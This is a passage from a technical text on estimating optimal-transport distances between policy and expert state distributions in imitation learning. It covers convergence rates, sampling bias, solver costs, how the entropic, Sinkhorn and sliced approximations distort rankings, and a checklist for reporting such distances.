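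*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains the slow convergence rate by counting balls. The number of balls of radius r needed to cover a d-dimensional space is proportional to r^(−d), so n samples leave gaps of order n^(−1/d), and the mass in those gaps has to travel about that far. A regular grid of 1,024 points in a ten-dimensional cube has only two points along each side, half a side apart. Using about a million points reduces the spacing to a quarter of a side.

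Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, showed that n^(−1/d) is the exact convergence rate for a d-dimensional distribution. Here d is the dimension of the distribution itself, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. The Humanoid task has hundreds of coordinates, but the states of a robot repeating one stride stay close to a curve. A newly trained agent that falls in many different ways visits more varied states, so estimating its distribution may take far more samples than estimating the expert's.

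Sampling error also tends to increase the measured distance, which on average is at least as large as the true one. For any fixed function f, the difference between the two samples' mean values of f equals the true difference on average. But W_1 uses whichever f separates the samples best, so it also includes differences due to chance.

Suppose a policy spends half its time in each of two cells, one unit apart. The true distance between the policy and itself is 0, but the average measured distance between two separate samples from it is 0.5 with one state per sample, 0.375 with two and about 0.056 with 100. Averaging over many small batches doesn't reduce this error, so a million batches of two still give about 0.375. A learner can therefore look further from the expert than another learner does just because it has fewer recordings.

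Consecutive states in a trajectory are not independent. Wang (2026), in *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures*, cites a result for a randomly moving point tracked continuously for time t. In five or more dimensions, the error is of order t^(−1/(d−2)), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 2⁸ = 256 times as long. This result applies to long-run averages, but a discounted occupancy measure depends mostly on early steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps account for 90% of the weight, so we need more trajectories rather than longer ones, which add little.

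### What the calculation costs

Zhu and colleagues give the time for an exact solution as order n³ log n for two distributions with n points each, so doubling n makes it take a little over eight times as long. Each Sinkhorn iteration takes time and memory of order n².

Millard and Baheri used a grid of 10,125 points for the two-link pendulum, with nine values for each of two angles, five for each of two speeds and five for the action. The cost matrix has 10,125², or about 100 million, entries and takes up roughly 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Ignoring constants, an exact solution takes about 10 trillion operations, while a Sinkhorn iteration takes about 100 million. Doubling the number of values for each of the five coordinates would give 324,000 points and a matrix of 840 gigabytes.

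This is why their grids for the harder tasks were so coarse that the merged rewards did worse than simple averaging. A coarse grid also changes the distance. Rounding that moves each state by at most r can change W_1 by up to 2r. With four coordinates between 0 and 1 and five evenly spaced values for each, r is 0.25, so the error can be as large as 0.5.

Sinkhorn's total running time depends on the accuracy required. Zhu and colleagues cite a bound of order n²C² log n / τ², where C is the largest cost and τ is the permitted error, so halving τ quadruples the bound. The guarantee also requires adjusting ε, the weight of the entropy penalty, to suit τ. If the iterations stop too early, the plan's rows or columns don't add up to the right masses, and its cost can be lower than the true minimum. Millard and Baheri used ten iterations per barycentre step and an ε of 0.5 for all four control tasks.

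Faster methods exist for special cases. Zhu and colleagues describe HiRef, a 2025 method that matches two datasets of n points each in time that grows only slightly faster than n. It is this fast only when the cost matrix has low-rank structure, and it finds the exact answer only if it solves every subproblem optimally, which solvers can't guarantee in practice.

### What the approximations change

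The next example compares four learners with an expert that spends half its time one metre east of the centre of a room and half one metre west. One learner copies the expert exactly, one stays at the centre, one splits its time between the points one metre north and south of the centre, and one copies the expert but one metre further north. The table shows squared distances and entropic costs with ε = 2.

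| Learner | W_2², exact | Entropic cost | Sinkhorn divergence | Sliced W_2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the centre | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| North and south | 2 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Copy, shifted north | 1 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The entropic cost is lower for the learner at the centre than for the exact copy. The learner at the centre has only one possible transport plan, and that plan has no entropy penalty. For the exact copy, matching every point to itself would give zero transport distance but a large entropy penalty, so the best plan swaps 12% of the mass between east and west. Training an agent to minimise this cost would therefore give it an incentive to stop copying the expert.

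The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half the cost of moving each distribution onto itself:

S(μ, ν) = W_ε(μ, ν) − ½W_ε(μ, μ) − ½W_ε(ν, ν)

where W_ε is the entropic cost. The exact copy then scores 0, but some blurring remains. The north–south learner now looks closer than the shifted copy, although its exact distance is greater. As ε grows, the divergence with squared distances approaches the squared distance between the two average positions. That is easy to estimate from samples but is zero for the north–south learner. The Sinkhorn divergence isn't a true metric either.

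Zhu and colleagues advise choosing ε on the scale of typical costs. If ε is too small, the iterations become slow and numerically unstable, and if it is too large, the geometry has little effect on the result. In this example, ε follows that advice because it equals the average squared distance between two states drawn from the expert's footprint, but the correction is still needed.

Sliced distances avoid the large matrix by projecting both distributions onto a line, calculating the distance there by sorting the points, and averaging over many directions. With L directions, this takes time of order Ln(d + log n). Wang shows that a sliced distance never exceeds the corresponding W_p, and that in finitely many dimensions one goes to zero exactly when the other does. Because each comparison is one-dimensional, the rate of convergence with sample size does not worsen with d. Wang proves this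 rate result for Markov processes too, which is harder because a projected Markov process need not be Markov.

But slicing can also change how the learners rank. The expert and the north–south learner have identical projections onto a diagonal, so the sliced distance makes this learner the closest of the three that don't copy the expert exactly. The sliced distance for a difference in a single direction also shrinks as dimensions are added. In ten dimensions, moving a point by 1 gives a sliced W_2 of only about 0.32. Slicing doesn't produce a transport plan between the original states. It also relies on straight-line geometry, so a wall causes the same problem as before unless the states are first mapped into a space where straight-line distances account for the wall.

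Estimates of some distances outside optimal transport also converge faster as the sample size n grows. Maximum mean discrepancy, for example, represents each distribution as a point in a function space and measures the distance between the points. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025) proves an error of order n^(−1/2) for a related family of distances, though the constant still depends on the dimension.

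### Checks for a reported distance

A researcher who reports a transport distance between policies can guard against most of these problems:

- Describe the ground metric in full, including the coordinates, units and scaling, and the training data if the metric is learned. Repeat the comparison with another plausible metric and report whether the order of the policies changes.
- Measure the distance between two independent sets of recordings of the same policy. A distance between different policies that is no larger than this could be due to chance.
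- Use the same number of trajectories for every policy, and repeat the calculation with half and a quarter of the data. If the distance is still falling as the data increase, it is probably too high.
- Give ε relative to typical costs, the number of iterations and the error in the plan's row and column totals. State whether the result is the plan's transport cost, the full entropic cost or the Sinkhorn divergence.
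- Compare the approximation with an exact solution on a subset small enough to solve. For a grid or a sliced distance, also vary the spacing or the number of directions.
- Change one component at a time. Zhu and colleagues recommend this because a new learned space and a new solver can each alter the result, and changing both at once hides which of them mattered.
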